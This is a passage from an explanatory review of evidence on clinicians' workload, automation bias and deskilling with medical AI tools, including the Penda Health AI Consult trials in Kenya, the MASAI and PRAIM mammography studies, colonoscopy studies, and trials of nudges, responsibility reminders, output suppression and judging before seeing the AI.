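The results were less favourable for AI that interprets images or warns of danger. One study in the review by Gong and colleagues followed radiologists at a German hospital before and after they got software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. The radiologists' diagnostic performance improved, but their NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly over the 91 cases. Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, which Gong and colleagues link to complex cases.

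At those speeds, a radiologist could read about 23 scans in six hours without the software and 16 with it. The unchanged workload score does not reflect this difference because it measures how demanding each scan felt, not how many were left unread at the end of the day.

In a paediatric emergency department in Atlanta, 40 clinicians and nurses rated their workload before and after the introduction of an AI model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 43 to 57. Gong and colleagues associate the rise with *alert fatigue*, in which frequent warnings tire staff and lead them to ignore some. Staff still rated their trust in the model at an average of 3.8 out of 5.

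A higher workload score can reflect worthwhile effort as well as wasted effort. A nurse's score would rise if the model prompted her to re-examine a feverish child she would otherwise have sent home, which is worth the extra work. It would also rise if the model prompted her to re-examine twenty healthy children, which probably isn't.

In a simulation with 44 Australian doctors and nurses, a decision support tool for managing massive blood transfusions lowered the workload score from 64.5 with paper instructions to 57.1. Another simulation, with 32 paediatric physicians, is harder to interpret because the review by Gong and colleagues contradicts itself. Its table shows mental demand falling from 11.8 to 6.3 with the tool, but its discussion describes no reduction in mental workload. Gong and colleagues have very low confidence in the evidence for both imaging AI and decision support.

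### Whether checking explains the difference

Gong and colleagues propose verification burden as a reason alerts and image markings can increase workload. A clinician has to check an alert against the patient's condition at the moment of decision, often while doing something else, but can usually edit a draft note at a calmer moment. This explanation is a hypothesis because no study in the review measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

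If checking were the main burden, as the hypothesis holds, conscientious clinicians should find scribes more tiring than alerts, because a visit note may contain dozens of statements and an alert only one. One possible reason they don't is that a scribe takes over typing they would have had to do anyway, while an alert gives them a new task. Another is that they check the notes only lightly. The workload scores are consistent with both explanations.

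AI scribes create some new work. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, 17 family physicians spent "nontrivial time" sorting and correcting the generated text before it went into the record. They also adapted how they talked during visits to suit both the scribe and the patient. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in simulated consultations, documentation took up 11.2% of the visit with a scribe and 36.3% without one. Visits with a scribe were also shorter on average, even including time to review the note, but that difference was not significant.

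Time spent editing a note is a poor measure of whether a physician has verified it. A physician might spend two minutes improving the wording without checking whether the note leaves out the patient's chest pain. Another might read the note once, remember the chest pain and add it in five seconds.

### From less work to better diagnosis

Researchers sometimes assume that less workload means fewer errors. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* reports that 40 clinicians' combined workload score fell from 221 without an AI scribe to 118 with one. The study concludes that such tools are essential for "decreasing medical errors", among other benefits, but it measured workload rather than errors. One of its authors is the chief clinical officer of the company that makes the scribe.

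The argument is reasonable about typing, because a physician who types while a patient talks may miss a hesitation or forget a follow-up question, and a scribe lets her listen. But writing the assessment can also prompt her to review her reasoning. A scribe may relieve her of both the typing and this review, and a lower NASA-TLX score would not show which mattered more.

Merriweather, Lyytinen and colleagues (2026), in *When better data meets better design*, surveyed 564 US physicians about their electronic records and tried to separate useful from wasted effort. The study did not test AI. They concluded that records that are easier to use reduce wasted effort, while better data increase useful effort by encouraging deeper thinking. The idea is sensible, but the survey supports it only weakly. It produced only one overall score for cognitive load, and physicians who rated their data more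 highly reported slightly lower load. The relationship became positive only in a statistical model that also accounted for ease of use and information overload, and calling the extra load "useful" was the researchers' interpretation.

Clinicians may not spend the saved effort on the same patient's diagnosis. Those in the study with the 30-day burnout result reported paying more attention to patients, but they were also more likely to agree that they could fit in extra urgent patients. If a clinic fills the saved time with more appointments, each patient may get no more thought than before.

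Studies that measured workload and performance in the same people found different relationships between the two. With Scout, workload fell and the average accuracy of the completed forms did not. In the prescribing experiment, students who missed dangerous medicines had lower cognitive load than those who didn't. The transfusion tool reduced workload and sped up decisions, but faster decisions are not necessarily correct.

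Tracking what clinicians look at can supplement their ratings, but it also has limits. Mammography readers' eye movements changed only slightly when they missed far more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. Some of the prescribing students opened the right reference page and still prescribed the dangerous medicine. To find out whether checking works, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong and whether clinicians correct them.

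Researchers could also ask clinicians to rate their workload after every case instead of once at the end. A clinician who checks the AI's output should usually find a case harder when the AI is wrong, because she has to resolve the conflict between its output and her own judgment. Suppose one clinician's workload averages 30 when the AI is right and 45 when it is wrong, and she catches most of its errors. A colleague's workload averages 30 in both situations, and he catches almost none. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, their averages across all cases are 30.75 and 30, so a study that reported only those averages would show almost the same workload for both.

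## Evidence from AI systems in routine care

Researchers who study AI in routine care can't safely plant errors in its output, so they rarely know which outputs are wrong. But they can observe clinicians treating real patients with a program they have used for months, and the program makes errors at its natural rate.

The main weakness of this evidence is that hospitals count only the errors somebody notices. If a program and a clinician both mistake a baby's heart defect for a cold, the record lists a cold and no error. Reported AI errors can also fall because clinicians are checking less and so finding fewer of them. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by asking other doctors to grade clinicians' notes, by tracking missed cancers that later cause symptoms, and by testing how physicians perform once the AI is switched off.

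### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to comment on their notes. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get comments.

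In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the system. The reviewers judged 115 of the AI's replies potentially harmful, and the clinicians' final notes wholly or partly reflected 67 of these (58%). The reviewers also found a safety risk in 547 of the clinicians' first notes, but the AI's advice removed or reduced the risk in only 118 (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than helpful advice.

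The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. A later audit of the replies with major safety concerns found that many were debatable, and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. She could "adopt" such advice by leaving her notes unchanged, whereas adopting a helpful correction required her to edit them. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of over-reliance would exclude these cases because the clinician was wrong before she saw the advice. A false endorsement may still do harm by discouraging her from reconsidering the treatment.

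Since January 2025, AI Consult has run in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and moves to the next, the software checks everything she has written so far. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell offers advice she can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can keep her plan.

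Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when clinicians sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then they had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field gave them the advice earlier, but when many clinicians used the tool at once, replies came too slowly to be useful. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

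WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an alert that worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a sign of a congenital heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

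### Fewer errors in the notes

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the background version in 15 clinics from the end of January to mid-April 2025. In each clinic, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the alerts. The AI also checked the other clinicians' notes but did not show them the results. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool used the notes to grade a random sample of 5,666 visits.

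| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in March and April | Visits per error avoided in March and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| history-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

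(The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.)

These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the alerts and 29% with them, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. The treatment grade also covered patient education and follow-up, which may partly explain why the treatment error rates were so high.

The graders saw only the notes, not the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the alerts wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who had always asked about vomiting but now wrote down the answer would get a better grade without having changed her care. Fuller notes probably explain part of the large fall in history-taking errors, but they are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

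When the language model GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may favour notes that another language model checked as clinicians wrote them. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The alerts also lengthened visits. The median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians with alerts and 13.0 minutes for those without, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. At those speeds, a clinician could see about 37 patients in eight hours without the alerts and 29 with them. Penda designed the tool to add as little cognitive load as possible, but the clinician survey covered quality of care and satisfaction rather than workload.

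### What clinicians did with the alerts

At first, many clinicians ignored the red alerts. In 35% to 40% of visits, at least one red alert was still unresolved at the end, and the figure was similar for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians and told each one how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in diagnostic and treatment errors grew over the same period, although faster software may have helped too.

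Clinicians can clear more alerts without judging them better. Graders found an error in 46% of the diagnoses that stayed red to the end and had no serious objection to the rest. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. A clinician who rightly overrules such an alert lowers her ranking. A hospital that rewards clearing alerts therefore encourages a high RAIR but may discourage a high RSR.

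Clinicians with the alerts also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. That is plausible, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid triggering alerts. To find out, Penda would have to switch the alerts off for a few weeks and have someone observe the consultations as well as grade the notes.

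A green tick could have the opposite effect and make a clinician stop thinking about a case too soon. Graders found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits in which the final result for the diagnosis was green, though the true share is uncertain because two graders often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. A green result therefore doesn't reliably mean that the diagnosis is right. The figure doesn't show that the tick made clinicians careless, because it includes clinicians who couldn't see it. Researchers could test for this effect by taking visits in which the first check of the diagnosis was green and comparing the final error rates of clinicians who saw the tick with those of clinicians for whom it was hidden.

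Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the alerts. The reviewers concluded that the AI's advice had not caused harm in any of them, but that in three it had failed to suggest a safer course. One of those three involved a woman who received a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

Patients can't be relied on to report such errors. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they expected.

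### Whether Kenyan patients did better

A separate trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and the trial involved more than 9,600 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. WEMU reports that six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

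WEMU instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was also not significant. The two percentages from Birmingham amount to a 10% increase. Adjusting for differences between the groups could reverse the direction of the effect, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

Either way, the trial was too small to settle the question. If every patient's result were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The true interval is probably wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By a similar rough calculation, a trial of that size could detect a change of 0.2 points.

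Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. The remaining alerts, fewer than 10%, may have been unsuitable. Measuring automation bias would require recording how often clinicians followed them.

Papers from 2026 that cite a "pragmatic, cluster-randomized trial" of generative AI in primary care are referring to this trial, whose title includes those words, according to the University of Birmingham. It is easily confused with the 2025 study, which the conference abstract *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026) also calls pragmatic and "cluster-assigned". Both studies tested AI Consult at Penda, so neither shows how well such alerts would work in another health system.

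### Breast scans that an AI marks as normal

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI, which scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how the score determined the number of readers. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A scan with a low score therefore had no second reader, and the score may also have reassured the first.

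In a mammography screening trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The trial's final results, published in January 2026, cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These are a good check on unnoticed errors because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93.

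A report by RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, describes this as a 12% lower chance of a cancer diagnosis after screening. However, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI was not unacceptably worse than double reading.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The trial's rates roughly reproduce these figures if sensitivity is the share of all cancers that radiologists found at screening:

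with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused the woman any problems, but the expert panel thinks most of the benefit is real.

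MASAI compares two ways of organising screening, so it can't show how a low AI score affects the radiologist who sees it. If low scores led radiologists to miss some cancers, the larger number that the AI helped them find could hide those misses.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The AI labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had read the scan and found nothing suspicious. Two radiologists still read every scan.

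Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and they used it somewhat more often for scans it had labelled normal. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read the scan, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests was about the same in both groups. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more callbacks (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The estimated benefit depends heavily on the adjustment.

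Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. That may be a sensible use of time, since many of the scans labelled normal were probably easier to read. Radiologists in the AI group also found only 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans, or about one in 7,700. Someone who read 100 of them a day would find a cancer about every 77 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

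The AI also labelled the scans of women whose radiologists chose not to use it, but kept the labels hidden. This allows a rough comparison:

| Scans the AI labelled normal | Label visible to at least one radiologist | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a group of radiologists for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

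Radiologists were as willing to question a scan when they could see the label as when it was hidden, so they did not automatically pass the scans with visible labels. However, they found cancer only about half as often in those scans. At the rate for hidden labels, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. In the eye-tracking experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI reduced readers' detection of the cancers it had missed by a similar proportion.

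The similarity may be a coincidence. There were only 45 cancers in total, so chance could account for most of the gap, and the counts are not adjusted for which radiologists read the scans. In many cases only one of the two radiologists saw the label, so its effect on an individual reader could be larger than the table suggests. The table also excludes cancers that both radiologists missed.

Even if the label caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts probably outweighed this harm. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 scans they had judged unsuspicious and accepted it on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. A programme can therefore find more cancers overall even if automation bias is as strong as in the experiments, because the AI rarely gives false reassurance. However, the women whose cancers are missed because of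 this bias are not the ones who benefit from the alerts.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

*Deskilling* is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with an aid. Mammography studies that leave the AI on can't detect it, since the AI may make up for any skill its users have lost. Two studies instead looked at how well physicians performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it. In a colonoscopy, a physician searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the video.

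The Hungarian site Life.hu summarises two studies of physicians' unaided performance. In a Polish study of 1,443 examinations without AI, physicians detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of those before AI was introduced and 22.4% of those afterwards. A 2026 Norwegian study followed 13 physicians through 5,013 examinations and found no significant change in their unaided performance.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the Polish result. If about half of the examinations came from each period, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall would run from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points. The interval would be wider if the change varied a lot between physicians.

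Confounding is a greater concern, and the researchers could not show that AI caused the fall. Once a clinic has AI, its physicians may use it for the patients most likely to have growths and examine the others without it. Detection without AI would then fall even if nobody had become less skilled. But the shift would have to be large to explain the whole fall. Suppose physicians find growths in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. To produce the Polish figures without any loss of skill, the share of high-risk patients among those examined without AI would have to drop from 42% to 12%. A smaller shift could explain part of the fall, as could heavier workloads or changes in staff.

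The Norwegian result is more reassuring if more of the examinations took place without AI. If all 5,013 did, half of them in each period, and physicians found growths in about 30%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, and the study would be unlikely to miss a six-point fall like the Polish one. With only 1,000 unaided examinations, the margin would be nearly six points, and the study could easily have missed such a fall. Thirteen physicians are also too few to show whether some people are more prone to deskilling than others.

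Both results could be right if the physicians had different exposure to AI. A physician who uses AI for every examination for a year gets less practice at searching without it than one who uses it on alternate days. Experience before using AI could matter too, since a specialist who has done thousands of unaided examinations may have more durable habits than a trainee.

If the Polish fall in detection was real and AI caused it, the effect on patients depends on how often physicians work without the AI. Suppose the AI raises detection by six percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers detection by six points when it is off. A clinic that used it for 90% of examinations would find growths in 48 more patients per 1,000 than before it adopted the AI, while a clinic that used it for 30% would find them in 24 fewer.

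The fall might also reflect lost attention rather than lost skill. A physician used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively when there are none, even if she can still recognise growths just as well. Researchers could test this by timing her search and showing her still images of growths. If she still recognised the growths but searched too quickly, a reminder that the AI was off might be enough, but if she had become worse at recognising them, she would need regular practice without it.

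## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Switching off the AI would keep clinicians from following its wrong advice, but it would also deprive them of its right advice. A useful countermeasure has to raise relative self-reliance (RSR), so that clinicians keep more of their right answers when the AI is wrong. It may also lower relative AI reliance (RAIR), so that they reject more of the AI's corrections when their own answer is wrong, but those rejected corrections must not outnumber the errors avoided.

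Researchers recommend remedies for over-reliance more often than they test them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that published reviews mostly propose training, explanations and human oversight without pooling evidence on whether they work. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Physicians with AI training still followed AI advice that contained deliberate errors. More recent studies have tested changes to what clinicians see when they make a decision.

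### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. In the nudge trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could open a panel with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, plus a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

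According to the registry entry by Qazi and colleagues, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether nudged physicians did better than they would have without ChatGPT.

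The abstract gives only this average over all six vignettes, not separate effects for wrong and right advice. If the vignettes counted equally, the nudge might have raised scores by 15 points where the advice was wrong and changed nothing where it was right. It could also have raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 where it was right, because physicians distrusted good advice. In a hospital where only 10% of recommendations are wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points, and the second would lower it by 2.5.

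The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because the same physicians saw both. The general accuracy figure probably helped less. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a figure from standard tests likely made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was.

The coloured light can be wrong too, and the trial may have made it look better than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 wrote the recommendations and was also one of the three models that rated them. When researchers plant an error, they replace what GPT-5.1 would have written with something it would probably rate poorly. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may well rate that mistake highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 95% from GPT-5.1 and 85% and 78% from the others, the average is 86% and the light is orange. Without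 GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 81.5% and the light would be red.

A light that misses errors can do more harm than no light, because physicians may check less when it isn't red. In an invented example, a physician without a light rejects 65 of 100 wrong recommendations. With a light, she rejects 90% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 50% of the others. If the light turns red for 80 of the 100, she rejects 82 in total. If it turns red for only 30, she rejects 62, three fewer than without the light. The light helps her only if it turns red for at least 38 of the 100. Penda's green tick was an imperfect signal of this kind.

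False warnings are also a problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 80 of these and for 90 of the 900 correct ones. More than half of the red lights are then false alarms. Physicians may reject correct recommendations that would have fixed their own errors, or learn to ignore the red lights.

### Reminders of who is responsible

Clinicians may check more carefully when they feel responsible for the result. Earlier experiments on accountability in Goddard's review had mixed results. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested several ways of assigning responsibility with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination, five easy and five difficult.

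For every vignette, physicians first gave their own diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses matched, the physicians went on to the next case; otherwise, they could revise their own.

The researchers told one group that the physician alone was responsible for the decision, and another that physician and AI shared responsibility equally. Whenever participants in a third group made a diagnosis that differed from ChatGPT's, they got a reminder to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision. Liu and Wu call this a *dynamic responsibility structure*. The researchers told the control group nothing about responsibility.

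| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| not mentioned (control) | 59.2% | | 15.0 points |
| physician alone | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 19.3 points |
| shared equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 38.3 points |
| dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 4.0 points |

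Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no clear difference, perhaps because those in the control group already assumed this. The answers could not harm a real patient or lead to a lawsuit, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of actual liability.

The dynamic group did best, but that doesn't show that the reminder reduced over-reliance. Physicians in this group changed their diagnoses more often than the control group after seeing ChatGPT's advice. They may have accepted more correct advice, which would raise RAIR and could leave RSR the same or lower. Liu and Wu don't report how often ChatGPT was right or how many changes were for the worse, so readers can't calculate either ratio.

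The result for the group with shared responsibility is harder to explain. These physicians also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, and neither their initial accuracy nor their rate of changes differed significantly from the dynamic group's. Yet their final accuracy was 22 points lower than the dynamic group's. They may have switched in the wrong cases, but with only 24 physicians per group, undetected differences in their first answers could also explain part of the gap. Both groups reported lower cognitive load than the control group, although the dynamic group had the best results and the shared-responsibility group had the worst.

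The reminder may not have been the only difference between the groups. The trial's protocol, ISRCTN's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, states that the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level, and mentions this for no other group. If only that group saw it, part of the benefit could have come from a confidence signal like the one in the nudge trial. The paper describes responsibility as the only difference.

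Liu and Wu measure the improvement in confidence by the gap, or absolute difference, between confidence and correctness. The gap of 4 points probably compares each physician's average confidence with her share of right answers. It can hardly be an average over single cases, because physicians would then have had to report almost no confidence in nearly every wrong answer.

On that reading, and if most physicians were overconfident, average confidence was about 74% in the control group and 76% in the dynamic group, so the gap shrank because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. A physician who is 70% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right has a gap of zero, but she can't tell from her confidence which three to check.

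Physicians also worked fast. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026) says the session took about 10 minutes, or less than a minute per vignette. A prompt to look again may help more when the first look was that short. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time. The reminders also never appear when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

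### Withholding doubtful output

A program can also hide AI output that is likely to mislead. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, using MRI scans of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Forty clinicians looked for ruptures in 200 ligaments, with and without AI. The AI improved their diagnoses overall, but the researchers linked 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made when using it to automation bias.

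Wang and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict when the AI would correct clinicians and when it would mislead them. They found a range of AI outputs that was more likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding these would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. That would remove about 19% of all the mistakes clinicians made with the AI (0.455 × 0.417), but the net reduction would be smaller because clinicians would also lose the corrections those outputs provided.

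Whether hiding an AI's output helps depends on how accurate the clinician is without it. The clinician in the earlier calculation, who is right 75% of the time alone, does equally well with or without an AI that is right in about 62% of cases. A program should hide its output from her only for types of case in which the AI is less accurate than that. For a clinician with the same RAIR and RSR who is right 90% of the time alone, the threshold is about 83%, and for one who is right 60% of the time, it is about 45%. A program that applied the expert's threshold to everyone would therefore hide some advice that would help beginners.

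Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations for *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. Withholding predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing them all was better when the AI was more accurate. With a realistic AI, withholding some predictions also often made the combined decisions fairer between groups of patients than showing them all. But when the human was more accurate than the AI, the human's decisions alone were fairer still.

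In *selective prediction*, the AI withholds doubtful output and tells the clinician that it has done so. Simulations of this approach usually assume that a clinician who gets no output decides as she would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients in vignettes.

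Selective prediction, which lets the AI abstain, recovered some of the accuracy lost to wrong output. However, clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained were more likely to fail to give a treatment the patient needed (a *false negative*). This effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

The following counts are invented. They cover 200 patients for whom the AI is unreliable, 100 who need a drug and 100 who don't.

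| What the clinician sees (invented counts) | Patients wrongly left untreated | Patients treated unnecessarily | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI in use | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| AI output always shown | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| output withheld, as simulations assume | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| output withheld, with a notice that the AI abstained | 40 | 15 | 55 |

Withholding the output cuts errors from 80 to 55, a smaller drop than a simulation would predict. Clinicians treat 30 fewer patients unnecessarily but leave five more who need treatment without it. If failing to treat someone is more than six times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily, clinicians do less harm when they see the unreliable output. That could easily be true for a dangerous infection treated with a short course of antibiotics.

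When the program gives no recommendation, clinicians may feel reassured, much as mammography readers seem to have been reassured when the AI overlooked a cancer and left it unmarked. A notice that the program could not assess the patient might work better than one that only says it has no recommendation, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Judging before seeing the AI

A more general safeguard is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such a step a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think before they can continue. The clinician has to examine the evidence herself, which keeps her in practice and gives her an answer to compare with the AI's. If the two answers agree, that is stronger evidence that they are right, because she reached hers independently.

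Some of the evidence is encouraging. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, fewer physicians were "deferential" to written explanations when they had made their own diagnosis first. In the German screening study, alerts that appeared only after radiologists had judged a scan unsuspicious led to extra cancer diagnoses.

But committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is far from complete protection. It barely helped the radiologists in Pesapane's study against falsified categories. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, yet they often gave up right answers when the AI was wrong. When Everett and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the AI first, the results slightly favoured seeing the AI first.

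One reason committing first could backfire is that people defend answers they have given, which would raise RSR and lower RAIR. In an invented but plausible example, the RSR of the clinician who is right 75% of the time might rise from 0.65 to 0.80 and her RAIR might fall from 0.64 to 0.55. The table shows the effect per 1,000 cases, again assuming that her errors and the AI's are independent.

| | Her errors the AI corrects | New errors the AI causes | Her accuracy |
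|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 90% of cases, seen first | 144 | 26 | 86.8% |
| AI right in 90% of cases, seen second | 124 | 15 | 85.9% |
| AI right in 60% of cases, seen first | 96 | 105 | 74.1% |
| AI right in 60% of cases, seen second | 83 | 60 | 77.3% |

With the more accurate AI, judging first prevents 11 errors but loses 20 corrections. With the less accurate one, it prevents 45 errors and loses 13 or 14 corrections. The case for judging first is strongest when the AI is new, untested on local patients, or known to do badly with some of them. A hospital might also accept slightly lower average accuracy if the errors the AI causes are more dangerous than the ones it corrects.

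Judging a scan before seeing the AI's label also takes time, and how much depends on how much work the AI was supposed to save. Radiologists in the German study typically spent 14 seconds less on scans the AI had labelled normal than on scans with no label. If they had to read every scan before seeing the label, they could lose up to 14 seconds on each scan labelled normal, or about 23 minutes per 100 such scans. The true loss would be smaller, because many of these scans are quick to read anyway. The alerts in the same study took little time because they appeared only when the AI disagreed with a finished reading.

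Clinicians could save time by writing down only their leading diagnosis, which would take about eight minutes for 25 patients at 20 seconds each. But clinicians who guess hastily may skip the search for evidence that is meant to protect them, and they may still defend their guess once they have written it down. In an emergency, even a short delay can be too long, so a warning that a patient is deteriorating should appear at once.

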